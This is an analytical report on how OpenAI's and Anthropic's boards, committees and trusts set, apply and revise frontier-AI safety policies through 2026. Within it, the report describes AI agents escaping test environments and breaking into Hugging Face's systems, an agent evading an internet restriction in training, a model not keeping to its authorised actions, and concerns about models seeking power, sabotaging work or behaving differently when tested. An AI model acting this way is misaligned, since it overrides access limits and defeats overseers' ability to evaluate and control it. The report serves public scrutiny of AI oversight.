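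| Changing | The chief executive or a designee, after the group's recommendation | The legal department determines which updates are needed, and material ones go to the board committee "for oversight" |

Material updates also go to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for EU compliance. OpenAI must publish the updates and its reasons for them within 30 days. Presenting a change "for oversight" is weaker than asking for approval, although the committee could presumably object using its powers under the attorneys general's terms.

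Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's 2026 policy a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. Its strongest example is the Framework's rule for Critical models, which requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The 2026 policy has no such rule. OpenAI can face legal penalties in California for breaking the 2026 policy, so a promise that appears only in the Framework may be much easier to abandon.

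The criticism is partly unfair, because the 2026 policy covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and adds harmful manipulation, which the older framework leaves out. But the voluntary policy is stricter about who can stop a very dangerous model during training.

### The Critical designation and release of GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation. OpenAI was also preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, and said in early August that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

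The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text did not contain that standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and testing. On August 18 it announced that it would rewrite the framework. New monitoring would add about 20% to its computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI resumed its largest training run on August 28, designated Astra as Critical on September 1 and began releasing it to selected customers on September 3. Not For Private Gain's September report found that OpenAI had still not updated the framework when it made the designation. Whether it has since published the new version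 is unconfirmed.

Whether OpenAI broke its own rule is debatable. It had described safeguards for Astra, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection against model theft and additional monitoring. The framework requires OpenAI to specify safeguards but does not say it must publish a general standard first. Stopping all work until a perfect document existed might also have delayed the safety testing required to produce it.

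But a standard constrains a company much less if the company writes it for a model it already has and wants to release. Managers can then choose safeguards they know the model can meet. Silicon Valley Bank's managers were in a similar position when they revised their assumptions after the bank had exceeded its limits. The committee would have been the natural body to approve a Critical standard before training resumed. *Not For Private Gain* and press reports attribute both the designation and the release to OpenAI as a company, without saying whether an executive or the committee decided.

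### The training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

In August OpenAI also began a two-week pause on some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. It announced a wider pause in September after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access. Later that month, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

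OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, attributes both the training pauses and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra to "we", without naming an executive or the committee as the decision-maker.

OpenAI was willing to delay its models in 2026, at considerable cost. Outsiders can't tell whether executives acted on their own initiative, followed a committee order, or anticipated one. The difference matters because a chief executive who chose to pause training can also choose to resume it, perhaps just as a competitor releases something better. If the committee ordered the pause, management would presumably need its agreement to start again.

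The pauses also show a gap in the committee's powers. The attorneys general's terms expressly let the committee halt a release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on models that OpenAI was still testing, so a committee that acted only when a model was ready for customers would have acted too late. The terms also let it oversee development and require other mitigations, which could well include a pause in training, but OpenAI has not explained how it interprets the terms.

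One way to close the gap would be to require approval before training continues. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company wants these documents to develop into safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It was still working on a framework to formalize the practice. This requirement would give the committee a natural point to intervene if the framework required the committee to approve the document, or at least receive it, before the run continued.

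The November post describes OpenAI's internal process more loosely than the Preparedness Framework does. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results for every covered model and determines whether it has crossed a threshold. According to the post, determinations about a model "may be reviewed" with the group, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The change could be careless wording, since OpenAI did not announce a smaller role for the group. But if the rewritten framework also uses "may", management could choose which findings the group sees, and the committee would have fewer independent judgments to rely on.

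### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On September 9, 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he would also attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment therefore appears to satisfy the requirement for a second nonprofit-only director, more than a month before the deadline.

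In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. One of his two main reasons was that AI systems might soon automate AI research, which could make their abilities grow extremely quickly. The other was that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing.

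Christiano put the risk of an outcome he thinks could kill most people at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. They imply a risk of nearly 6% in each of the second and third years, if it is equal in both. His first-year figure is 400 times the American benchmark for damage to a nuclear reactor's core. The comparison is rough, because he was estimating the risk from rapid progress in AI generally, while the benchmark applies to one reactor.

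Directors rarely write publicly, as Christiano has, that their company's whole industry is running an unacceptable risk. But he can't base a decision about one model directly on that view. Halting an OpenAI release would remove only part of a risk that several developers create, and it might help a less careful competitor. Christiano thinks that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require national and international coordination, although developers can do a lot alone, including slowing down. He is also one member of the committee, and OpenAI has published no risk tolerance that he could ask the others to apply.

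### The critics' case and OpenAI's reply

Christiano wrote that people should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders still have little information for judging the committee that way. OpenAI has not published the contract behind the committee's approval right, the board resolution that defines its authority or the company's interpretation of "safety and security". Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to disclose all three and to describe each occasion when the committee required a safeguard or delayed a model.

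OpenAI has not publicly announced any case in which the committee stopped a release. In May 2026, Kolter testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed a model on many other occasions. He said there had been no pushback. This sworn testimony is the best evidence that the committee has real influence. It also fits the idea that delaying one model provokes much less resistance than dismissing the chief executive. But Kolter's published testimony leaves out which models were delayed, for how long and why, so it is hard to know whether the committee has ever held back a release that executives badly wanted.

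The critics also doubt that the committee can find out enough to oversee the company. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so his words may not reflect how he sees the committee. But a committee with no staff of its own must rely mostly on management to tell it what has gone wrong, as Silicon Valley Bank's directors did.

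Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. A customer may want a new model as much as a shareholder does. The attorneys general's terms require most of the company's directors to be independent but let the board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His office alleges in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Foundation, which is supposed to oversee the company's safety decisions, is a defendant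 alongside the company, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on any of these claims. Press accounts describe a case based on public nuisance and unfair competition law, so the court may never rule directly on the terms Bonta negotiated in 2025.

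OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to its stronger safeguards. The reports were unusually detailed for a technology company and gave the critics much of their evidence. But they concern what the agents did, so they are a weaker answer to the complaint that the public doesn't know what the directors were told before the attack or what they decided after it.

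On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI also announced that staff from four outside organisations would work with it as "embedded assessors". Altman had promised such assessors "employee-like access" in September, and that month OpenAI signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that also covers outside auditing. Many AI safety researchers say the access falls far short of Altman's promise, NPR reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. Assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and is not on an approved list.

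OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Some restrictions are reasonable, since the assessors will see commercial secrets and security weaknesses. But those reasons don't apply to the committee, whose members are already entitled to demand information from management. OpenAI could let the assessors act for the committee, reporting directly to Kolter, and let any employee speak to them without telling management first. This would give the committee a source of information that the chief executive does not control, without requiring the company to reveal anything more to outsiders.

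## Anthropic's scaling policy: who sets, applies and changes it

Every change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has needed the approval of the company's board since the first version was published in September 2023. This is stricter than the rule at OpenAI, where the chief executive can change the safety framework without the board's approval, and on paper it is close to what American regulators expect of a large bank. Under this rule, Anthropic has revised the policy eight times in less than three years, and one of those revisions removed the original's central promise.

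### The first policy and its tests

The 2023 policy sorted risks into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Models of the time belonged to ASL-2, and the next level, ASL-3, included models that could help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards for its level, so it would have to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

The board approved this policy. To change it, the directors had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust and then vote. The trust has five trustees, who can elect a majority of the directors, and Anthropic designed it to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. The directors could adopt a change that the trustees opposed, although the trustees could later replace some directors.

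Managers applied the policy. One of them, the Responsible Scaling Officer, was in charge of implementing it.

The first version also specified some of the tests, which gave directors some control over how staff measured danger. But in 2024 staff replaced one of the specified tests of how well a model could work autonomously, without updating the policy. Anthropic believed the new test was better, but later acknowledged that the policy could be read as requiring an update, which would have meant a board vote.

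Version 2.0, dated October 15, 2024, removed the question by no longer specifying tests. Staff instead had to make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. This is a fair point, but the revision also meant that Anthropic's directors no longer had to approve the kind of change in measurement that had brought Silicon Valley Bank back within its limit.

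Anthropic disclosed three other shortfalls from the policy's first year. Staff finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The tests in one subject weren't designed to confirm the required safety margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods). Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

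Anthropic deserves credit for admitting that it missed a deadline by three days, which few companies would do. But in the new version of the policy it also extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin. In three of the four cases, including the replaced test, Anthropic moved the rule closer to what its staff had done. It argued that the short interval had forced teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and that nobody could yet predict the right margin. Both arguments may be correct, but a sceptical director would still have wanted to hear them from someone who had not missed the requirement.

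### Who applies the policy

Since version 2.0 of the policy, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer have decided together whether a model has crossed a threshold. AI Productivity reported in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, had become the Responsible Scaling Officer. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, appears to be the latest.

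| | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (from October 2024) | Version 3.4 (from July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes thresholds and changes | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same |
| Who approves them | The board, after consulting the trust | The same |
| Who decides about a model | The chief executive and the officer | The same |
| When the board and trust are told | Before a release goes ahead | Promptly after the two executives approve a Risk Report |
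| Exceptions | Temporary measures if ASL-3 safeguards are not ready | No formal waiver, but the officer interprets the policy |

A Risk Report assesses the dangers of all Anthropic's released models and some internal ones. Staff draft it and collect criticism from colleagues. The two executives then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the trust. The criticism is valuable because it shows directors where staff disagreed with the conclusion, and Silicon Valley Bank's board had nothing comparable.

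The rule on informing the board and the trust has a timing weakness because it applies only to Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when a significantly more capable model goes on sale, but the rule does not cover that analysis. Directors may well hear about a launch in other ways, but under the policy alone they could first receive the full assessment of a model after customers had been using it for weeks.

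The Responsible Scaling Officer also has more roles than a bank would give one person. The officer proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, receives reports of violations and settles questions of interpretation. The policy does not specify who appoints or dismisses the officer, whereas a bank's board must approve the appointment and dismissal of its risk officer. If Kaplan still holds the post, both people who decide about a model are founders who stand to gain a great deal from its success.

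Anthropic has some checks on the officer. Employees can report a suspected violation to another executive, and a complaint about the officer must also go to a director. The board receives a quarterly summary of all such reports. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company has followed the main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

Staff are a further check, because at least 200 of them must receive each Risk Report with nothing removed. Until July 2026 all employees with regular security clearance were entitled to the full report, but they now get a version with minimal redactions. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, TheZvi's close reading of the company's share prospectus, gives a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September, so 200 is about 4% of employees. The company has good reasons to restrict sensitive information as it grows, but the restriction leaves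 fewer people who could notice that a published conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence.

### The changes before Claude Opus 4

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards. The company's evaluators had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic had revised its scaling policy twice in the preceding eight weeks.

Version 2.1, dated March 31, mostly added thresholds. One covered models that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons, as NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported. Another covered models that could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. But the revision also ended a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time the company reached ASL-3.

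On the day of the release, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out the missing promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the abilities that would require ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which test whether a model is nearing those abilities, and that these were still missing.

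Both sides were partly right, because Anthropic had stated the next thresholds in general terms but had not published the tests. Anthropic reasoned in its changelog that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so it would reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The company's web page on the policy mentions this new commitment but not the promise it replaced, which a reader would find only in the changelog or a marked-up copy of the text.

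If Anthropic had kept its old promise, it would have set the next limit before it had a model to release, which OpenAI did not do with its Critical standard. The new promise doesn't fully serve that purpose. Anthropic announced that it had "ruled out" that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 safeguards. It may well have been right, but it reached that conclusion with tests it had chosen while developing the model.

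Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, eight days before the release, changed the ASL-3 standard for protecting a model's weights, the files needed to run it. Under the previous standard, Anthropic did not have to protect the weights against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a skilled foreign intelligence service. The revision extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

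Anthropic argued that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people having access to an unguarded model. It said they were more likely to get that access through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft of the weights, which few employees could carry out. This argument is plausible but incomplete, because an employee who stole the weights and put them online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model, and Anthropic could not fix that leak as it could patch a jailbreak.

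The timing raises a further doubt, because Anthropic made the change just before a model had to meet the standard for the first time. If insiders had never belonged in the standard, Anthropic could have excluded them in October 2024, when it rewrote the standard and clarified which attackers it covered. A director could have asked whether Opus 4's security would have passed under the text of May 13. If the security would have passed, the change could have waited until after the release; otherwise, the board was in effect granting an exemption.

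The policy already had a more open way to grant one. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to act promptly "to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The test was loose, and managers would have judged what was acceptable. But using this provision would have meant conceding that the safeguards fell short of the standard, whereas once the board had amended the standard, they might meet it.

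### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause pledge

The second major change removed Anthropic's pledge not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic made this change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, and which the company described as a comprehensive rewrite. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company states that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally.

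Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors and apply only to "highly capable" models, a term that roughly means models able to automate AI research. As of version 3.4, they work as follows:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead, and nobody else will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
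| All competitors at this level can make that argument for their own models | Delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction in risk |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor is less careful | None |

The last row is not in the policy, but it follows from the others and is probably the most likely situation. Several companies are close to each other, and one careless competitor would be enough to release Anthropic from any duty to wait. Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, as version 3.1 clarified in April 2026.

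Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes Kaplan telling TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

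Tech Trenches accepts the reasoning but objects that a commitment has little value if the company drops it once it becomes a disadvantage. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the pledge and $380 billion when it abandoned it. The article does not claim that the valuation caused the change, and the timing alone could not show that it did.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is more favourable. GovAI thinks honesty about constraints is better than a commitment Anthropic would not keep. It values the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account, and it worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their policies.

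GovAI makes a good point about honesty, because a false promise can mislead governments into thinking they needn't act. But Anthropic gave up the pledge for all future cases when, by its own account, the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It could instead have kept the pledge and let the board and the trust suspend it if a less careful competitor caught up. The company would have had the same freedom to compete, but someone would have had to name the competitor, present the evidence and ask for a vote.

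The policy already required board approval and consultation with the trust, so the directors had to approve version 3.0. Neither the changelog nor Anthropic's page on the policy records how they voted or what the trustees advised.

### What the board gained and lost

Anthropic might justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. If this argument "plays a major role" in a decision, version 3.4 requires both the board and the trust to explicitly approve the Risk Report. This is the only real power the version gives them over individual decisions, and the trust's only veto over a decision about models. OpenAI's clause on rivals' models requires no such approval from its board.

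However, the two executives write the justification, and the policy does not specify who determines whether the argument about competitors played a major role. The executives could describe the absolute risk as acceptable and mention competitors only in passing, in which case the board and the trust would only receive the report. The trust could close this gap by deciding for itself whether a report needs its approval.

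The board has lost control over many of Anthropic's plans for future safeguards. Under versions 2.0 to 2.2, the policy itself contained the safeguards that each threshold required, and only the board could change them. Many of the plans are now in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which management shares with the board and the trust but can change without their approval. Anthropic describes the Roadmap's contents as public goals, "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress.

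So far the company has reported meeting goals, not missing them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it had until January 1, 2027 to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to find flaws. It reported success in October 2026, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. This goal was demanding and had a clear test. Another goal required only that Anthropic launch several ambitious security research projects. It reported meeting that goal in April, then set more detailed goals for the projects. A board that had to approve the Roadmap could have insisted on such detailed goals from the start.

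The trust's position has improved slightly since February. Version 3.2, adopted in April 2026, lets the trustees request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and guarantees them regular briefings. Otherwise, an outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their criticisms. This could give the trustees an assessment that neither Amodei nor the Responsible Scaling Officer controls. TheZvi doubts they are suited to this task, calling the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

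### Judging models in 2026

On February 10, 2026, two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing all of an entry-level researcher's work. It admitted that ruling out that level of ability with confidence was becoming harder and depended on judgments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, similar to the one the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic called the finding "our determination". The version of the policy then in force required Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer to make that determination.

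The company handled this close call sensibly by taking a precaution without waiting to settle the question. But the current policy has no threshold for entry-level research. The nearest threshold is met only if models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic must now discuss sabotage in every Risk Report, which partly makes up for the missing threshold.

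Anthropic has revised the definition of dramatic acceleration twice since February, in versions 3.1 and 3.4. The wording matters because it can greatly change how large a gain meets the definition. If computing power triples in an ordinary year and training methods become three times as efficient, the overall gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would then require a company to make two years' gains in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

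Suppose a chip shortage means that researchers working without AI could achieve only a threefold gain in a year, and AI tools bring the gain back up to the usual ninefold. AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, because a ninefold gain would otherwise take two years (3 × 3 = 9). But progress is no faster than in an ordinary year. Version 3.4 makes clear that a model with this effect does not cross the threshold.

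Anthropic reasons that the threshold should apply to progress that keeps accelerating, and that steady progress gives no strong reason to expect acceleration. This view is coherent, but it means that a model could be doing a very large share of the company's research without triggering the duties that apply to highly capable models. The threshold also depends on an estimate of the ordinary rate of progress. A manager who assumed a tenfold gain in ordinary years would set the threshold at 100 rather than 81, and the policy does not require the board to approve that assumption.

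Anthropic revised its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 to make it "better track the threat model of concern". The threshold now covers a model that could replace scarce experts in creating a new weapon that might do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The model would have to enable a well-funded team to complete the whole process, from designing the agent to deploying it, without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists who could otherwise guide them. A model that greatly helped with only one stage might therefore fall below the threshold.

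The consequences of crossing the threshold are also smaller than they would have been under the old policy. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal it. That would probably require security close to SL4, a level that the research organisation RAND defines as able to withstand most operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, and to advise governments. The two executives could therefore find that a model had crossed the threshold and still release it under weaker safeguards than the company recommends for all developers.

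The "risk-benefit determination" in each Risk Report now matters more. In it, Anthropic explains whether a model's benefits justify its risks. No stated probability or number of deaths limits this judgment. In effect, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer set the company's risk tolerance again with every report, and the directors learn what it is from the report.

They also have to trust evidence that Anthropic itself considers limited. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the company warned in its draft prospectus that models may notice when they are being tested, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

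### The pauses in summer and autumn

Anthropic paused some training and its external cybersecurity evaluations in summer 2026. On July 30 it had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet and other systems during security tests, and blamed a misconfigured test environment run by another company. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the external evaluations of unreleased models stopped for "several weeks" and the internal ones briefly. By August 31 Anthropic had built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

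Press accounts attribute both the pause and the restart to the company, but whether the board had a say in either is unconfirmed. The policy did not require the board's involvement. It gives the Responsible Scaling Officer authority to approve decisions to develop models but has no rule about who must agree before paused work resumes. OpenAI's framework has the same gap.

On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, and its chair Max Tegmark criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. It is unconfirmed which threshold was involved or whether the directors voted on the activation.

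Later that month Amodei announced that the company would postpone the first stage of training of its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that he called this a precaution, not a response to any incident, and said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress. The company would use the extra time to protect model weights and improve the standards for its models' behaviour. Dozens of employees moved from building new models to security and monitoring. The shares were up 8% at the time of the report.

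The postponement is good evidence that Anthropic's executives will accept a delay that no rule requires. It is much weaker evidence about the board, because the report names only Amodei. If the decision was his, he can also decide in January that the safeguards are good enough.

### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic disclosed in a prospectus filed in October 2026 that its board has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Neither is an Anthropic executive, so the committee is more independent of management than OpenAI's was while Altman sat on it.

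The committee's mandate is unconfirmed, including whether it can approve a threshold or stop a release. The scaling policy suggests that the committee's role is to review. Version 3.4 does not mention a committee. It reserves changes to the policy for the board and decisions about models for the two executives, and it reserves for the board and the trust any reports that rely heavily on competitors' risks. The board could still have delegated some of its authority to the committee in a separate document, as Delaware companies often do.

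Even a committee that only reviews could be useful. Two directors can meet at short notice and spend a day on a Risk Report that the full board would discuss for an hour. Narasimhan also comes from an industry in which a company can't sell a product until a regulator has examined the trial results. But the committee would need its own right to information, because under the policy the executives send their reports to the full board after making the decision. Anthropic could let the committee see the staff's draft and the internal criticism when Amodei does.

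### Did the board constrain management or ratify its proposals?

The public record contains no case in which Anthropic's directors rejected or amended a proposed change to the policy, but this doesn't show that they never did. Boards usually settle disagreements before a vote, and a chief executive who expects a refusal won't make the proposal. Version 3.2, which gave the trust more power, may have begun as a request from the trustees or the directors.

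Anthropic considers the original policy a successful "forcing function" because the prospect of reaching a threshold made teams build safeguards they might otherwise have put off. The ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 are probably the best example. However, the policy could have had this effect even if the board had approved everything management sent it, since the pressure came from a published promise that employees and outsiders could cite when pressing the company to keep it.

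Several of the revisions came as a model approached a threshold or had to meet a standard for the first time. That timing is some reason to suspect that the board is too compliant, but a conscientious board would also allow revisions then, because a company learns most about a badly drawn threshold when a model gets near it.

Anthropic added thresholds in 2024 and March 2025, but since then the rules that could delay a model have mostly become looser. The security standard covers fewer attackers, the pledge to pause has gone, and the definition of dramatic acceleration is narrower. If the company were only correcting mistakes, one would expect it to tighten the limits about as often as it loosened them. The disclosure rules have mostly become stricter, with regular Risk Reports, outside reviewers and a duty to reveal when the company has removed something. Managers who wanted to keep their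 freedom to act, and were willing to explain themselves, would have proposed roughly this set of changes. The published versions give little sign that the directors wanted something else.

The consequences of a refusal also matter. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, asks who at Anthropic "actually gets to say no" when safety and commercial interests conflict. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly and has to act through the directors it elects. The founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A director considering a refusal would also remember that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and that he returned as chief executive within days.

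Anthropic could settle much of the question by publishing a few details about each revision. The most useful would be management's original draft, which readers could compare with the version the board adopted. The date directors received the draft would show whether they had weeks to consider version 2.2 or only the days before a launch. The trustees' advice would show whether the board had ever overruled them. If some of this is too sensitive to publish, the outside firm that checks the company's procedures each year could read the minutes and report whether the directors changed anything.

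## Anthropic's owners: trust, founders, cloud investors and public shareholders

Anthropic's board must approve every change to the company's scaling policy, so whoever chooses the directors has some control over the thresholds. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The seven founders in effect choose the other three, if at least four founders agree. Amazon and Google each own a large stake that generally carries no vote, but they supply much of the computing power Anthropic needs. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, but public shareholders have almost no say in who sits on the board.

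### How the trust got its seats

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Brian Israel, its general counsel in 2024, told TIME that this status gives directors "a flexibility, not a mandate". Directors may put safety ahead of profit, and shareholders would find it harder to sue them for doing so, but the public has no obvious way to sue them if they don't. In 2023 the founders set up the trust so that people with no stake in the company's profits would eventually choose most of the directors.

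The trust gained its seats in stages as Anthropic raised money. In May 2024 it elected its first director, Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent, to the then five-member board. The schedule gave it a second seat that July and a third that November, which made a majority.

In November 2023, investors and customers asked Israel whether Anthropic could have a crisis like OpenAI's, and he told them it couldn't. Shareholders still elected most of the board at the time. His answer now looks too confident, because the trust's directors could vote to dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's directors did, and employees could threaten to leave.

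Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees, who included Paul Christiano, now a member of OpenAI's safety committee. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, which pays trustees only for their time and service. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and one empty seat as of October. Neil "Buddy" Shah runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

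None of the four trustees is an AI safety researcher by profession, although AI safety is one of the fields Anthropic wants trustees to know well. They may not need to be, since their main job is to choose directors, not to judge test results. But a trustee who can't tell whether a threshold is too loose will also struggle to tell whether a director is overseeing it well.

### The five classes of share

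Before the listing, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a new structure giving the founders voting control over most corporate matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. Two people familiar with an earlier plan for such votes said it was meant to help insulate the leaders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

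| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders, which has the only share | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
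| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

General votes cover matters that go to shareholders as a whole, such as shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. According to The Straits Times' report on the draft filing, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, two of those seats go to Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president and board chair. Anthropic had not yet named the third director.

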